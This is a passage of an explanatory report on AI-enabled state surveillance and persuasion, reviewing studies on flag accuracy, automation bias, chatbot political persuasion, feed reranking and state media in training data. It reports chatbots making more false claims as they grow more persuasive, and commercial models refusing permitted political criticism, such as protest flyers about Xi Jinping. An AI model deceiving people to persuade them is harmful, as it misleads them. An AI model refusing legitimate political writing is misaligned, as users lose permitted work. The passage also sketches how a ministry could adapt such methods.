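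A second check can help a lot. The table assumes that each new check is as accurate as the first, covers only people still under suspicion, and has errors unrelated to those of earlier checks.

| Checks | Saboteurs still flagged | Innocent people still flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 990 | 99,990 | 1% |
| Two | 980 | 1,000 | 49% |
| Three | 970 | 10 | 99% |

The last assumption is the hardest to meet. If one of Irena's friends jokes about burning down the ministry and the first model misunderstands, a second model that reads the same joke may well misunderstand it too. If the second check cleared only half of the innocent people, 50,000 of them would still be flagged, and just 2% of the flags would be right. The ministry would do better to check the friend's purchases or movements, which would probably not lead to the same mistake.

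It could also flag only the people the model is most confident about, and accept that it will miss many saboteurs. Lermen and colleagues examined this approach for matching accounts. They ran one version of their method on 5,000 Reddit accounts that had a match and 5,000 that did not. They estimated from the results that even if only one account in 10,000 had a match, the method could find 9% of the matches while getting 90% of its guesses right.

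That estimate depends on a false-alarm rate of about one in a million, which a test on 5,000 accounts cannot establish. If the true rate were one in 5,000, more than a third of such tests would still produce no false alarms. At that rate, only about 4% of the guesses would be right. The researchers warn that results for very rare matches vary a lot.

The model's flags are more often right when the ministry wants a list of ordinary opponents, because there are many more of them to find. If a million of the 10 million people oppose the hospital closure, the original model flags 990,000 of them and 90,000 others, so 11 flags in 12 are right. Real models may be much less accurate. At roughly the 80% accuracy GPT-4o achieved in identifying Reddit users' political party, the ministry would correctly flag 800,000 opponents and wrongly flag 1.8 million other people. Still, cheap monitoring is better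 suited to finding widespread discontent than to finding a handful of plotters, though governments usually justify it as a way to find plotters.

### Why wrong flags may not stop a government

A government that wants to catch saboteurs needs most of its flags to be right, but it can frighten people with less reliable flags as long as obedience is much safer than disobedience. Suppose a ministry uses a model that flags 99% of people who plan to march and 1% of people who don't, and punishes everyone it flags. If marchers are rare enough, most of the people it punishes will be innocent. Everyone still has a strong reason to stay at home, because planning to march raises their chance of punishment from 1% to 99%.

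Fear therefore depends on the gap between those two chances, not on the share of flags that are correct. People also have to believe the gap exists. If everyone Irena knows who was punished had done nothing, she may conclude that the ministry picks people at random.

The ministry can also choose a punishment that requires almost no resources. Arresting 100,000 innocent people would fill every prison in the country, but the ministry could instead send them a text message that says "we know about your plans". Hussain and Vincent cite reports that Chinese officials have sometimes acted on uncertain results from the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a system that checks people for supposed signs of instability.

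### Confident models and trusting officials

A second check by a person works only if the person is willing to overrule the machine. Models make this harder when their stated confidence is too high. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (Sun and Li, 2025) found that five LLMs overestimated the chance that their answers to reasoning problems were right by 20% to 60%. The overestimate was larger when the models were less confident.

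Newer models are better at judging whether their own answers are right, at least in some tasks. In Wen and Li's experiments, the six strongest set-ups with web search were right in 89% to 97% of the cases they marked as high or very high confidence. But the same confidence label can correspond to different levels of accuracy in different models. When Gemini 3.1 Pro marked its confidence as "high", it was right only 44% of the time, compared with 97% for "very high". DeepSeek-V4 Flash was right in 99% of its "very high" cases with web search and in 55% without it. An official who has learned to trust one system's confidence labels may trust another's too much.

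Wrong answers can also put particular people under suspicion. When the right name appeared in the search results but the model gave a different answer, it named another real person in 81.6% of cases. An official who receives a name, an address and a plausible explanation may not realise how weak the match was. Chad Marlow, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, told WIRED that the wording of a request also matters, because asking Flock's tool to find criminal patterns will produce a different answer from asking whether there are any.

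Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. In an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 people labelled data with help from an AI system and were less likely to correct its mistakes when doing so took extra effort. Flock's software warns police about possible mistakes, according to TechRadar's *Flock's AI search tool for police officers has been reverse engineered* (2026), but the warnings don't make checking any quicker.

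Training may reduce automation bias. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), 236 cadets at the American military academy West Point tried to identify a target, then received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. They were less prone to automation bias than 702 members of the public who had done the same task. But the cadets were answering a survey, with no superior waiting for a result. Just Security points out that a real analyst may fear blame for ignoring a correct flag more than for acting on a false one.

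Better models may not solve this. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people missed more of a system's errors when it was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. If the ministry's model improves, officers will see fewer mistakes and may stop looking for them. An officer who read Irena's messages before seeing the model's result would check it more independently, but would need more time for each case.

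## Whether conversation with AI changes minds, and whether personal data helps

Knowing that Irena worries about her mother helps the ministry persuade Irena only if a conversation with AI can change her mind and the AI is more persuasive when it knows about that worry. Experiments show fairly clearly that conversations with AI shift political opinions, often by more than campaign advertisements do. The personal data researchers have tested so far adds very little to this effect, but they have not tested the kind of data a ministry would have.

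### Nineteen models and 707 issues

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments. British adults rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for one side, and then rated it again. The conversations covered 707 issues and lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

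The paper reports 76,977 participants, and *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary in *Nature*, repeats the figure. But that total adds up the samples of three studies, and many people took part in more than one. The studies included 42,357 different people, which is still far more than in most research on persuasion.

Conversation persuaded people more than a written message did. A 200-word text by GPT-4.5 moved opinion by 6.9 points, and a conversation with the same model moved it by 3.6 points more. A version of GPT-4o from August 2024 moved opinion by 8.6 points and a version from March 2025 by 11.8. The two were probably the same size but differed in post-training, the further training that developers give a model after it has learned to predict text. Training a model with ten times as much computing power had a smaller effect, adding about 1.6 points.

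The researchers then tried post-training aimed at persuasion itself. Their most successful method worked in three steps at each turn of the conversation:

1. The chatbot drafts at least 12 possible replies.
2. A second model, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations, predicts how far each reply would move the person.
3. The program sends the reply with the highest prediction.

This method resembles the middle of the loop that Chollet described. It raised the average effect of two freely downloadable models by 2.3 points, from 7.3. When Hackenburg and colleagues applied it to the smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, the effect rose from about 6 points to 9, which matched the 2024 version of GPT-4o. Llama 3.1 8B can run on a laptop, but the whole system could not, because a version of GPT-4o scored the replies. The method added only 0.6 points on commercial models. The paper's headline figure, that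 post-training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%, therefore describes the best case.

Models told to argue with facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, 27% more than the 8.3 points for models told simply to be as persuasive as possible. Two techniques that human campaigners use did worse than the simple instruction: drawing out a person's views at length before arguing, and presenting the policy in terms of the person's moral values.

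To estimate what someone could achieve by combining every advantage, the researchers used a statistical model to select the 500 conversations predicted to be most persuasive. These moved opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed.

### Elections and advertisements

People may easily change their minds about a policy they have never thought much about, but most voters know which candidate they prefer. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, randomly assigned people to talk to an AI model that supported one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 American election or the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. In the American experiment, more than 2,300 people exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Vargiu and Nai report that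 these conversations raised support for the model's candidate by 2 to 3 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Conversations about a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs moved opinion by more than 10 points.

A shift of 2 or 3 points on such a scale does not mean that 2% or 3% of voters changed sides, because most may have become only slightly warmer towards a candidate they still would not vote for. The effects were larger than the usual effects of video advertisements, but those were measured in other experiments with other participants.

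Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, directly compared chatbots with an advertisement. Their two experiments had 19,145 participants in total. In the first, in August 2025, some Americans watched a 30-to-60-second video advertisement in which a person argued that immigrants without legal status should qualify for lower college fees. Others discussed the question with one of four chatbots, and a placebo group watched an unrelated video. The advertisement raised support for the policy by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by 20.3.

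In the team's earlier experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet only matched the human advocate, at about 13 points. The human result has hardly changed since, so the newer chatbots seem to have done better than the human advocate because they became more persuasive.

The evidence on their other issue, the minimum wage, is weaker. A technical fault showed participants a blank page instead of the advertisement, so the researchers used a result from their earlier work and adjusted it for differences between the samples. This gave an estimate of 5.9 points for the advertisement, compared with 13.6 for the chatbots.

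The second experiment, in November 2025, left out the advertisement and had each chatbot argue against the participant's existing view. Compared with the placebo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed the position of 18.7% more people, GPT-5 15.6%, Gemini 3 14.7% and Grok 4 11.8%. The chatbots tried to persuade in every conversation of the first experiment and in all but one of the second, in which Claude set out both sides instead.

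An advertisement takes less than a minute, while the typical chatbot in the first experiment wrote 614 words over seven exchanges. The chatbots were therefore more persuasive partly because people spent more time with them, which a campaign cannot count on outside an experiment.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

Early research suggested that AI persuades about as well as people do. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found practically no difference. Its search for studies ended in May 2025, and the models tested ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

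Newer models are more persuasive than skilled people. Hackenburg and colleagues ran a contest between October 2025 and May 2026 in which a website paired participants with a human or an AI model, such as Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, without telling them which. Four experiments produced 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The effects in the table are on a scale from 0 to 100, and the comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

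| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| The best from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The researchers gave the humans a good chance against the AI. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues themselves, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The tournament began with 1,154 members of the public, and only about the top tenth went on to face the AI. No individual outperformed the AI by more than chance would explain.

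Coaching helped the debaters very little. For eight hours, 43 of them used a tool that let them argue with the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their own earlier conversations. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable claims, but their persuasive effect rose by only about a point, which may have been due to chance.

The AI's advantage over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers held its replies to roughly human length and speed. It normally wrote 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half.

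The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write, which limits where the result applies. In a spoken conversation, the AI cannot talk faster than its listener can follow, so its advantage may be smaller. The experiment also stopped the human persuaders from pasting in text, whereas a real campaigner could prepare arguments in advance or have an AI write them. The people were also strangers to each other, and a friend or a doctor might compete better with the AI than a debating champion did.

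### More claims, and more false ones

The slowed-down AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across all the types of human and machine persuader in the first two experiments, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness. Participants also gave the slowed-down AI lower ratings, mainly for the strength of its arguments and how much they had learned. The difference in ratings for warmth was much smaller.

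The 2025 experiments also suggest that later claims add less than earlier ones. Across the different instructions, each extra claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. At that rate, the slowed-down AI should have lost 7.5 points by making 25 fewer claims, but it lost 4.2.

Chen and colleagues challenge part of this explanation. They gave their chatbots the same instruction to argue with facts and found no overall benefit. It seemed to make Claude Sonnet 4.5 a little more persuasive, but GPT-5's effect fell from 20.4 points to 11.0. They also had an AI model rate 4,790 conversations for the strategies used. Citing sources and numbers had no clear link to how far people moved. Urging people to do something, such as sign a petition, had the strongest link, but a chatbot may be more likely to suggest a petition once someone already seems convinced, so this doesn't prove that the suggestion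 persuaded them. The GPT-5 results come from random assignment, so they do show that telling a talkative model to add more facts can backfire.

A model that makes more claims may also make more false ones. Hackenburg and colleagues extracted 466,769 claims from their 2025 conversations and had an AI model with web search check them. Professional fact-checkers who rated a sample mostly agreed with its scores. Overall, 81% of the claims were more accurate than not. But the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate:

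- The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than the version of August 2024, and the share of its claims that were accurate was about 13 percentage points lower.
- When told to argue with facts, the newer version was accurate in 62% of its claims, compared with 78% under other instructions.
- In the 500 conversations picked as most persuasive, the models made 22.5 claims each and 30% were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% on average. That is about seven false claims per conversation instead of one.

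The falsehoods themselves do not seem to persuade people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. An honest persuader may therefore be as effective as a dishonest one, provided it has enough true things to say.

People also failed to penalise the false claims. In the 2026 contest, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no connection with whether participants felt lied to. False claims were as strongly associated with a sense of having learned something as true ones were. If listeners cannot tell the difference, accuracy depends on whoever builds and instructs the model. Some models in the contest were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate, so a developer can evidently build a persuasive model that also gets its facts right.

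Lin and colleagues instructed their models to stick to the facts, but in every country studied, the models made more inaccurate claims when arguing for right-leaning candidates than for left-leaning ones. Someone who talks to a chatbot for only one side cannot notice this difference.

Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search*, found that conversation with AI can also inform people, improving their political knowledge as much as searching the web did. Whether a persuasive chatbot informs or misleads people overall depends partly on what it replaces, since much human campaigning is also selective or misleading.

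Under the definition of manipulation that El-Sayed and Brown use, an argument made of true and relevant facts is fair persuasion. That definition is hard to apply when an AI makes 37 claims in 15 minutes, because nobody can check that many in the time and some people may take the number itself as a sign that the case is strong. Hackenburg and colleagues could not tell whether people were persuaded by the number of claims or by finding one convincing argument among them.

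### From opinions to actions

A government that wants people to vote, pay or stay at home cares more about what they do than what they think. In experiments with 14,779 British adults, Hackenburg and colleagues had AI models try to get people to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A signature counted only if the person went to a separate website, gave their name and email address, and agreed to receive messages from the organisation.

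In the first experiment, people who had discussed the petition with an AI were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign than people who had chatted about something neutral. In the second, the difference was 19.7 points. The AI also persuaded people in the first experiment to give the organisation an average of 8 pence more from a bonus payment.

The methods that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. This held across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment and eight strategies in the second. How much people said they had learned correlated closely with changes in their opinions, but not with signing.

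This is weaker evidence than it sounds because there were so few combinations to compare. A real correlation between opinion effects and signing of about 0.5 in the first experiment, or even 0.8 in the second, could easily have been missed by chance. The strategies also produced similar numbers of signatures, which made any relationship harder to detect. The safer conclusion is that the best method for changing minds may not be the best for getting people to act.

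The last experiment in the 2026 contest measured how much of a £1 bonus people gave to Save the Children. The human persuaders were canvassers from a British fundraising firm that had collected more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence. The researchers had told Claude to explain what a donation achieves in practice, a strategy that had worked in the petition experiments.

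The canvassers normally work on doorsteps or in the street, where they can smile and wait for an answer, so having to type kept them from using much of their skill. Giving up part of a £1 bonus or signing a petition is also a small sacrifice, whereas Irena would risk her job by marching. An AI that can get people to give 20 pence may have no effect on whether they take a risk like that.

### How long the effects last

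Several teams questioned participants again weeks or months later.

| Experiment | Time since the conversation | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|
| Chen, Kalla and colleagues in 2025, on college fees | Five weeks | 58% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues in 2025, with GPT-4o | One month | 36% to 42% |
| Lin and colleagues, on the American election | One month | About a third |
| Hackenburg and colleagues in 2026, on British policies | Five to ten months | 14% |

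Together, these figures suggest that opinions slip back quickly at first and then more slowly. If people lost 60% of the remaining effect every month, almost nothing would be left after ten months, whereas the 2026 study still found 1.9 points. But the experiments used different models and issues, so the comparison is rough.

The human persuaders' combined effect in the contest also faded, from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. When people received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, those who had talked to the AI no longer donated measurably more than the others.

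At least part of the original change was probably real, because a small effect remained ten months later. Some participants may have changed their answers only because they guessed what the researchers wanted, but they would have had little reason to keep doing so after that long.

### What personal data adds

Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments are the best test of personalisation on its own, because the researchers compared models that had information about a person with models that did not. They personalised the models in three ways. The simplest was to give the model the person's starting opinion and written reasons for it. The second was to train models on conversations that included the opinion, the reasons and nine facts about the person, such as age, sex, education, ideology and party. The third was to have the model that scored possible replies use the same details to choose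 between them.

Personalisation added an average of 0.43 points (likely range 0.22 to 0.64) to an effect of 8.5, and no method added more than a point. So the gain is almost certainly real, but it is about a fifth of the gain from the instruction to use facts.

Other researchers have found larger benefits. Sandra Matz and colleagues reported in 2024 that short messages ChatGPT tailored to traits such as the reader's personality were more influential than untailored ones. In a 2025 study, Francesco Salvi and colleagues had GPT-4 debate people online and found that it was more persuasive than human debaters when it had personal information about the person it was debating. These results conflict with the 2025 experiments less than they seem to, because the researchers asked different questions.

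Salvi's main comparison, between an AI with personal data and a human, shows that such an AI can beat a person, but the AI might have done nearly as well without the data. Hölbling and colleagues list 300 participants in that comparison and 300 in the one without personal data. If a study has two groups of 150 and people's answers typically vary by 20 points, chance alone would produce a gap of more than 4.5 points about once in twenty attempts. A study of that size could not detect a gain of 0.43 points, and any significant gain it reported would probably be an overestimate.

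Some studies of short messages measure persuasion by asking people how convincing a message seems. Hölbling and colleagues warn that such ratings can overstate how much people would change their views. Their meta-analysis cannot settle the dispute, because it compares AI with humans and only one of its 12 comparisons involved personalisation.

In *Testing Theories of Political Persuasion Using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found that neither tailoring nor interactive conversation was much more persuasive than a single generic AI message. The larger 2025 experiments did find an advantage for conversation. Argyle and colleagues may have missed it because their samples were small, and they could have missed a small benefit from tailoring too.

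Personalisation can help only if different people respond to different arguments. Suppose an argument about ambulances would move Irena by 12 points and her neighbour by 4, while an argument about taxes would do the reverse. Sending each of them the more persuasive argument moves them by 12 points on average, compared with 8 if both get the same one. If each person's better argument moves them by 8.5 points and the other by 8, matching gains only a quarter of a point. The experiments suggest that most people are closer to the second case, since a given argument tends to work on either nearly everyone or hardly anyone.

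The "unpersonalised" models in these experiments could still respond to what people revealed as they talked. If Irena tells a chatbot that she is afraid for her mother, it can use that without any file on her. The 0.43 points therefore measure only what advance knowledge adds to what a person reveals in several minutes of conversation. Advance knowledge might help more when a persuader can send only one message.

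The files also held only nine facts and a paragraph of opinion, while a state or a large company could draw on years of private messages. No experiment gave a model the equivalent of Irena's group chats, medical worries and arguments with her sister, and tested whether that made it more persuasive. Such data might help a great deal, or it might add nothing to what her age and stated reasons already suggest.

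Even when personal data doesn't improve the messages, it can help a persuader choose whom to contact. In the 2025 experiments, the average AI moved people who initially disagreed by 15.2 points, compared with 9.4 for participants as a whole. That 5.8-point gap is more than ten times the gain from tailoring, although people who already agree have less room to move. A campaign seeking signatures would do better to contact people who already support the cause, because the AI's effect on signing was concentrated among them. For either purpose, the ministry needs to know little more about Irena than which side she is on, and models can often predict people's politics from their writing.

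### Paid volunteers and short conversations

Nearly all the participants in these experiments were paid volunteers from Prolific who were used to reading instructions and had to type their replies. Reweighting the 2025 sample to match the British population by age, sex and education barely changed the results. But weighting cannot correct for differences between people who sign up to talk to strangers for money and people who never would. Comparisons between methods are probably more reliable than the estimated size of any single effect.

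Participants were also paid, which helped secure their attention. In the 2025 experiments they could stop after two exchanges and still get their fee, but they continued for seven on average, so something besides the money held their interest. They had already set the time aside, though. At home, Irena could close the chat when the subject of ambulances came up, and in the earlier Meta trial few people accepted an invitation to talk about politics.

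According to Nature Asia (2025), participants in Lin and colleagues' experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them. People who know this may argue back, so an AI that hides its purpose could have a larger effect. But they may also pay closer attention to its arguments than they would to a passing remark from an assistant helping them with a form. In the contest with debaters, participants didn't know whether they were talking to a human, so the results are little guide to how people react to an argument they know comes from a machine.

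All the AI persuaders in these experiments used text. A synthetic voice or face might build more trust, or people might find it unpleasant. Studies of political messages have found that video persuades only slightly better than text, so adding a voice or face may make only a modest difference. Better models may make a larger one. The newest models tested date from the first half of 2026.

The biggest gap in the evidence is the effect of long-term use. Amodei predicts that AI could change people's beliefs through months or years of daily contact, but most conversations in these experiments lasted less than 15 minutes. No study has given people an assistant that remembers them, helps them with their work and worries for months, and occasionally argues for a political position.

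Such an assistant would have advantages over the chatbots in the experiments. It would not have to find an audience, it could learn which arguments work on its user, and it could return to a subject before the effect of the last conversation wore off. Its user might also trust it because it had been right about other things. But people's views may shift only so far, and people may grow tired of the subject or notice the repeated attempts to persuade them.

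The short experiments cannot show which of these would dominate. If a weekly conversation about one policy produced a lasting shift of 1.9 points each time and the shifts added up, someone's opinion would move by 99 points on a 100-point scale within a year, which is hardly believable. If each conversation only restored what had faded since the last one, the shift would stay near the 13 points that a single conversation achieved, for as long as the conversations continued.

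## Whether control of feeds and chatbot answers shifts opinion

A ministry that controls what Irena sees can try to influence her opinion without arguing with her. It can show her more posts by people who support the closure and fewer by people who oppose it, or have a chatbot leave the lost beds out of its answer. This kind of influence also reaches people who would never start a political conversation with a chatbot.

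Experiments on feeds have produced results that seem to conflict, but whether people had already been using the algorithm explains some of the difference. Researchers have traced how a government's control of the press can affect chatbots' answers, but not how much those answers affect readers.

### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, worked with outside academics on a series of experiments around the 2020 American election. In the best known, researchers moved some users who had agreed to take part from the normal feed to a chronological one, which shows the newest posts first (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023, *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?*).

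Iyer (2023) reports in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* that the share of content from untrustworthy sources in these people's Facebook feeds rose by more than two-thirds, while the share of uncivil content fell by almost half. They also spent much less time on the platforms. But after three months, the researchers found no significant change in political knowledge, in how far apart people stood on the issues, or in affective polarisation (hostility towards the opposing party).

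Other experiments in the series gave similar results. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports an experiment that cut content from politically like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 users. The cut had no measurable effect on eight attitudes, including views of the candidates and belief in false claims. In another experiment, Meta removed every reshared post from people's feeds. The share of news from untrustworthy sources fell from 6.2% to 2.5%, and polarisation stayed the same.

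These results are among the sceptics' best evidence. One likely reason for them is that politics and news are a small part of what people see on Facebook, so even a big change to the feed may only slightly change what a person hears about an election overall.

Meta's involvement is a weakness of these studies. Michael Wagner, the professor who evaluated the collaboration, called them rigorous but said that Meta had set the agenda in ways that reduced the researchers' independence. Meta also changed its normal feed while the chronological experiment was running. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024), Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues point out that the company introduced 63 emergency changes around the election to make untrustworthy news less visible. They estimate that untrustworthy news fell by about 24% as a share of news views. The comparison group was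 therefore using an algorithm that suppressed such news more than usual for part of the experiment.

This casts more doubt on the experiment's findings about untrustworthy content than on those about attitudes, although Meta's usual algorithm might have affected attitudes more. The episode also shows how freely a platform's owner can act, since Meta altered a whole country's feed during an election and the public still does not know exactly when most of the changes took effect or what they did.

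### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Everyone in the chronological-feed experiment had already been using Meta's algorithms, so the researchers could measure the effect of turning an algorithm off, but not how it had affected people when they first started using it.

In 2023, X users could choose between a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed and an algorithmic feed that added posts from other accounts and ranked all the posts. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues recruited 4,965 active American users without X's help, randomly assigned each to one of the feeds, and paid them to use it for about seven weeks.

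Before the experiment, 1,206 of these people had used the chronological feed and 3,759 the algorithmic one. The table shows, in percentage points, how much those who had to switch feeds differed from those who kept the same one.

| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritise issues important to Republicans, such as crime and immigration | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Consider the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
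| Lack a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follow a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

Switching the algorithm on moved people in a conservative direction, but switching it off had no measurable effect. The group that could switch it off was three times as large, so the experiment would probably have detected an equally large shift back.

The size of the shift is less certain. The likely range for the 4.7 points on policy priorities is 0.7 to 8.7, so the effect could be anywhere from trivial to large. The evidence is stronger for an index that combines all the questions about policy and current events, which moved by 0.12 standard deviations, or about an eighth of the typical spread in people's answers.

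The algorithm did not measurably change which party people identified with or how hostile they felt towards the other one. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that these loyalties are too rigid to shift in a few weeks. But people can start to worry more about crime without changing party, and that may be enough for a government. If Irena's feed fills up with posts about tram delays and burglaries, she may still dislike the ministry and oppose the closure but think about the hospital less often.

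The shift also seems to have come mainly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views barely changed. The sample was too small to establish this difference reliably, but the pattern fits the sceptics' view that people mostly accept messages they already lean towards.

### Why switching it off changed so little

To look for an explanation, Gauthier and colleagues used a browser extension, installed by some participants, to record the first 100 posts they would see under each setting. The algorithm raised the share of conservative posts from 14.6% to 17.1% and the share of posts by political activists from 21.5% to 27.3%. It cut the share of posts by news organisations from 26.7% to 11.3%.

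People who switched the algorithm on also began to follow some of the accounts it favoured, especially those of conservative activists, so posts from these accounts appeared in their chronological feeds too. By the end of the experiment, the share of posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds was 9 percentage points higher than for people who had never switched. If they had then turned the algorithm off, they would still have seen much of what it had introduced them to.

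The same thing could happen to Irena. Suppose the platform recommends five cheerful accounts that support the closure, and she follows two of them. In spring she switches to the chronological feed because she has stopped trusting the algorithm. She still sees posts from the two accounts, and she now regards them as her own choice.

This would explain the results from Facebook and Instagram. Those users had already spent a long time with the algorithm, as had the people on X who switched it off, and neither group changed its views. It also fits experiments in which people stopped using Facebook, which removes the accounts they follow as well as the algorithm. Leaving Facebook reduced political polarisation in 2018. In 2020 it lowered reported support for Trump, though that result missed the significance threshold set in advance.

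The explanation is plausible but unproven. Nobody in the X experiment switched the algorithm on and later off again, so the researchers inferred that the effect persisted by comparing two different groups. Those who had already chosen the chronological feed were older and better educated, and more of them used X for serious news. Adjusting for such differences did not change the results, but the researchers could not adjust for unmeasured traits, such as a wish to be in control.

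The evidence on followed accounts is also thinner than the evidence on opinions. Only 556 of the people who began on the chronological feed let the researchers see whom they followed. And they didn't randomly assign anyone to follow particular accounts, so the people who followed new accounts may not be the ones who changed their minds.

The experiment also does not show that anyone at X wanted this outcome. It took place after Elon Musk bought the company but about a year before he endorsed Trump, and an earlier study found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content when the company introduced it in 2016.

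### Reranking a feed on purpose

In a third experiment, which came closer to deliberate steering, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues reordered the X feeds of 1,256 Americans during the summer before the 2024 election. They reported it in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes and Partisan Animosity* (2024), and *Science* published a version in 2025.

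They too worked without X's cooperation. Participants installed a browser extension that rearranged the feed before they saw it, in three steps:

1. It intercepted the posts that X was about to show and sent them to the researchers' server.
2. A language model checked each political post for eight kinds of content, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between the parties. The researchers treated a post as polarising if it contained at least four.
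3. The program moved those posts further down the feed for one group. For another, it added extra ones taken from other participants' feeds.

After a week, the researchers asked people how warmly they felt towards the opposing party on a scale from 0 to 100. Those who saw fewer polarising posts felt 2.1 points warmer than their comparison group, and those who saw more felt 2.5 points colder than theirs. Piccardi and colleagues equate each change with at least three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties, which makes a shift of about two points sound large. Both estimates are uncertain, and the likely range for the size of each effect begins only just above zero.

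Still, the intervention was small. The group that became more hostile saw an average of 11 extra posts a day, and 74% of participants said they had not noticed the extension affecting their experience of X. Time spent on the platform and the number of posts shared did not measurably fall, so an owner might be able to make the same change without losing users.

The result seems to contradict Gauthier and colleagues, who found no change in hostility between the parties. But X's algorithm promotes posts that people engage with, whereas Piccardi and colleagues selected posts for their hostility, and these drew no more engagement than other political posts. The size and direction of a feed's effect on people probably depend on the kind of posts it selects.

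The ministry could adapt the method by checking posts for one thing, such as whether they make the march sound worth joining, instead of the eight kinds of polarising content. The platform would have to check each post only once, however many people saw it.

Piccardi and colleagues measured feelings, though, not opinions about policy or willingness to act. Their final survey took place the day after the experiment ended, so nobody knows how long the change lasted. By then, the extra anger and sadness that people had reported while scrolling no longer appeared in their answers.

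### A chatbot as a filter

Someone reading a feed can see who wrote a post and may find a different view by scrolling far enough. A chatbot combines many sources into one answer, often without showing what it left out.

Chatbots filter most visibly by refusing requests. Meta's Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews the company's content decisions, asked ten commercial models to write political criticism. Osmonbekov (2026), in *'Multi-part case study on China's media'*, reports that they refused 34% of the requests about five countries with restrictive speech laws and 14% of those about five freer countries. The testers were in Australia, where those laws do not apply. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping but wrote all five about Donald Trump. Google's Gemini 3 Flash and xAI's Grok 4 Fast refused nothing, so developers can evidently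 avoid these refusals.

Unlike a refusal, a slanted chatbot answer doesn't show people that they are missing something. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) investigates one way answers can become slanted without anyone tampering with the chatbot. Models learn from text on the internet, and a government that controls the press also controls much of the text in its country's language. The paper tests this idea in six studies, five of which concern China.

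### From state media to training data

The first study looked for government text in CulturaX, an open collection of web pages that developers use to train models. The researchers compared its 189.5 million Chinese documents with two sets of state material: news articles scripted by the Communist Party's Publicity Department, and articles from the official study app Xuexi Qiangguo. They counted a document as a match if it shared enough five-word sequences with either set.

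About 3.1 million documents matched. They made up 1.64% of the total, about 41 times the share that came from Chinese Wikipedia. According to *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*, a page on the study's companion website, the rate reached 24% among documents that mentioned the party's plenums, the meetings of its Central Committee. The training data therefore contains an especially high share of official text on the subjects the government cares about most.

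Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not disclose their training data and might have filtered this material out, so the second study tested whether their models had memorised it. The researchers gave each model the first half of a distinctive phrase from state media and asked it to continue. Each model correctly completed between 3% and 10% of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for phrases from ordinary Chinese web pages.

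This is good evidence that the models had seen the phrases, though perhaps on other websites that copied them. It does not show that the phrases affected what the models say about China.

### From training data to answers

The third study provides the clearest evidence of cause and effect, because the researchers controlled the additional training data. They started with Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta whose original training data contained little or no Chinese state media. They then trained some copies further on scripted Chinese news, some on other state-controlled Chinese news and some on general Chinese web pages.

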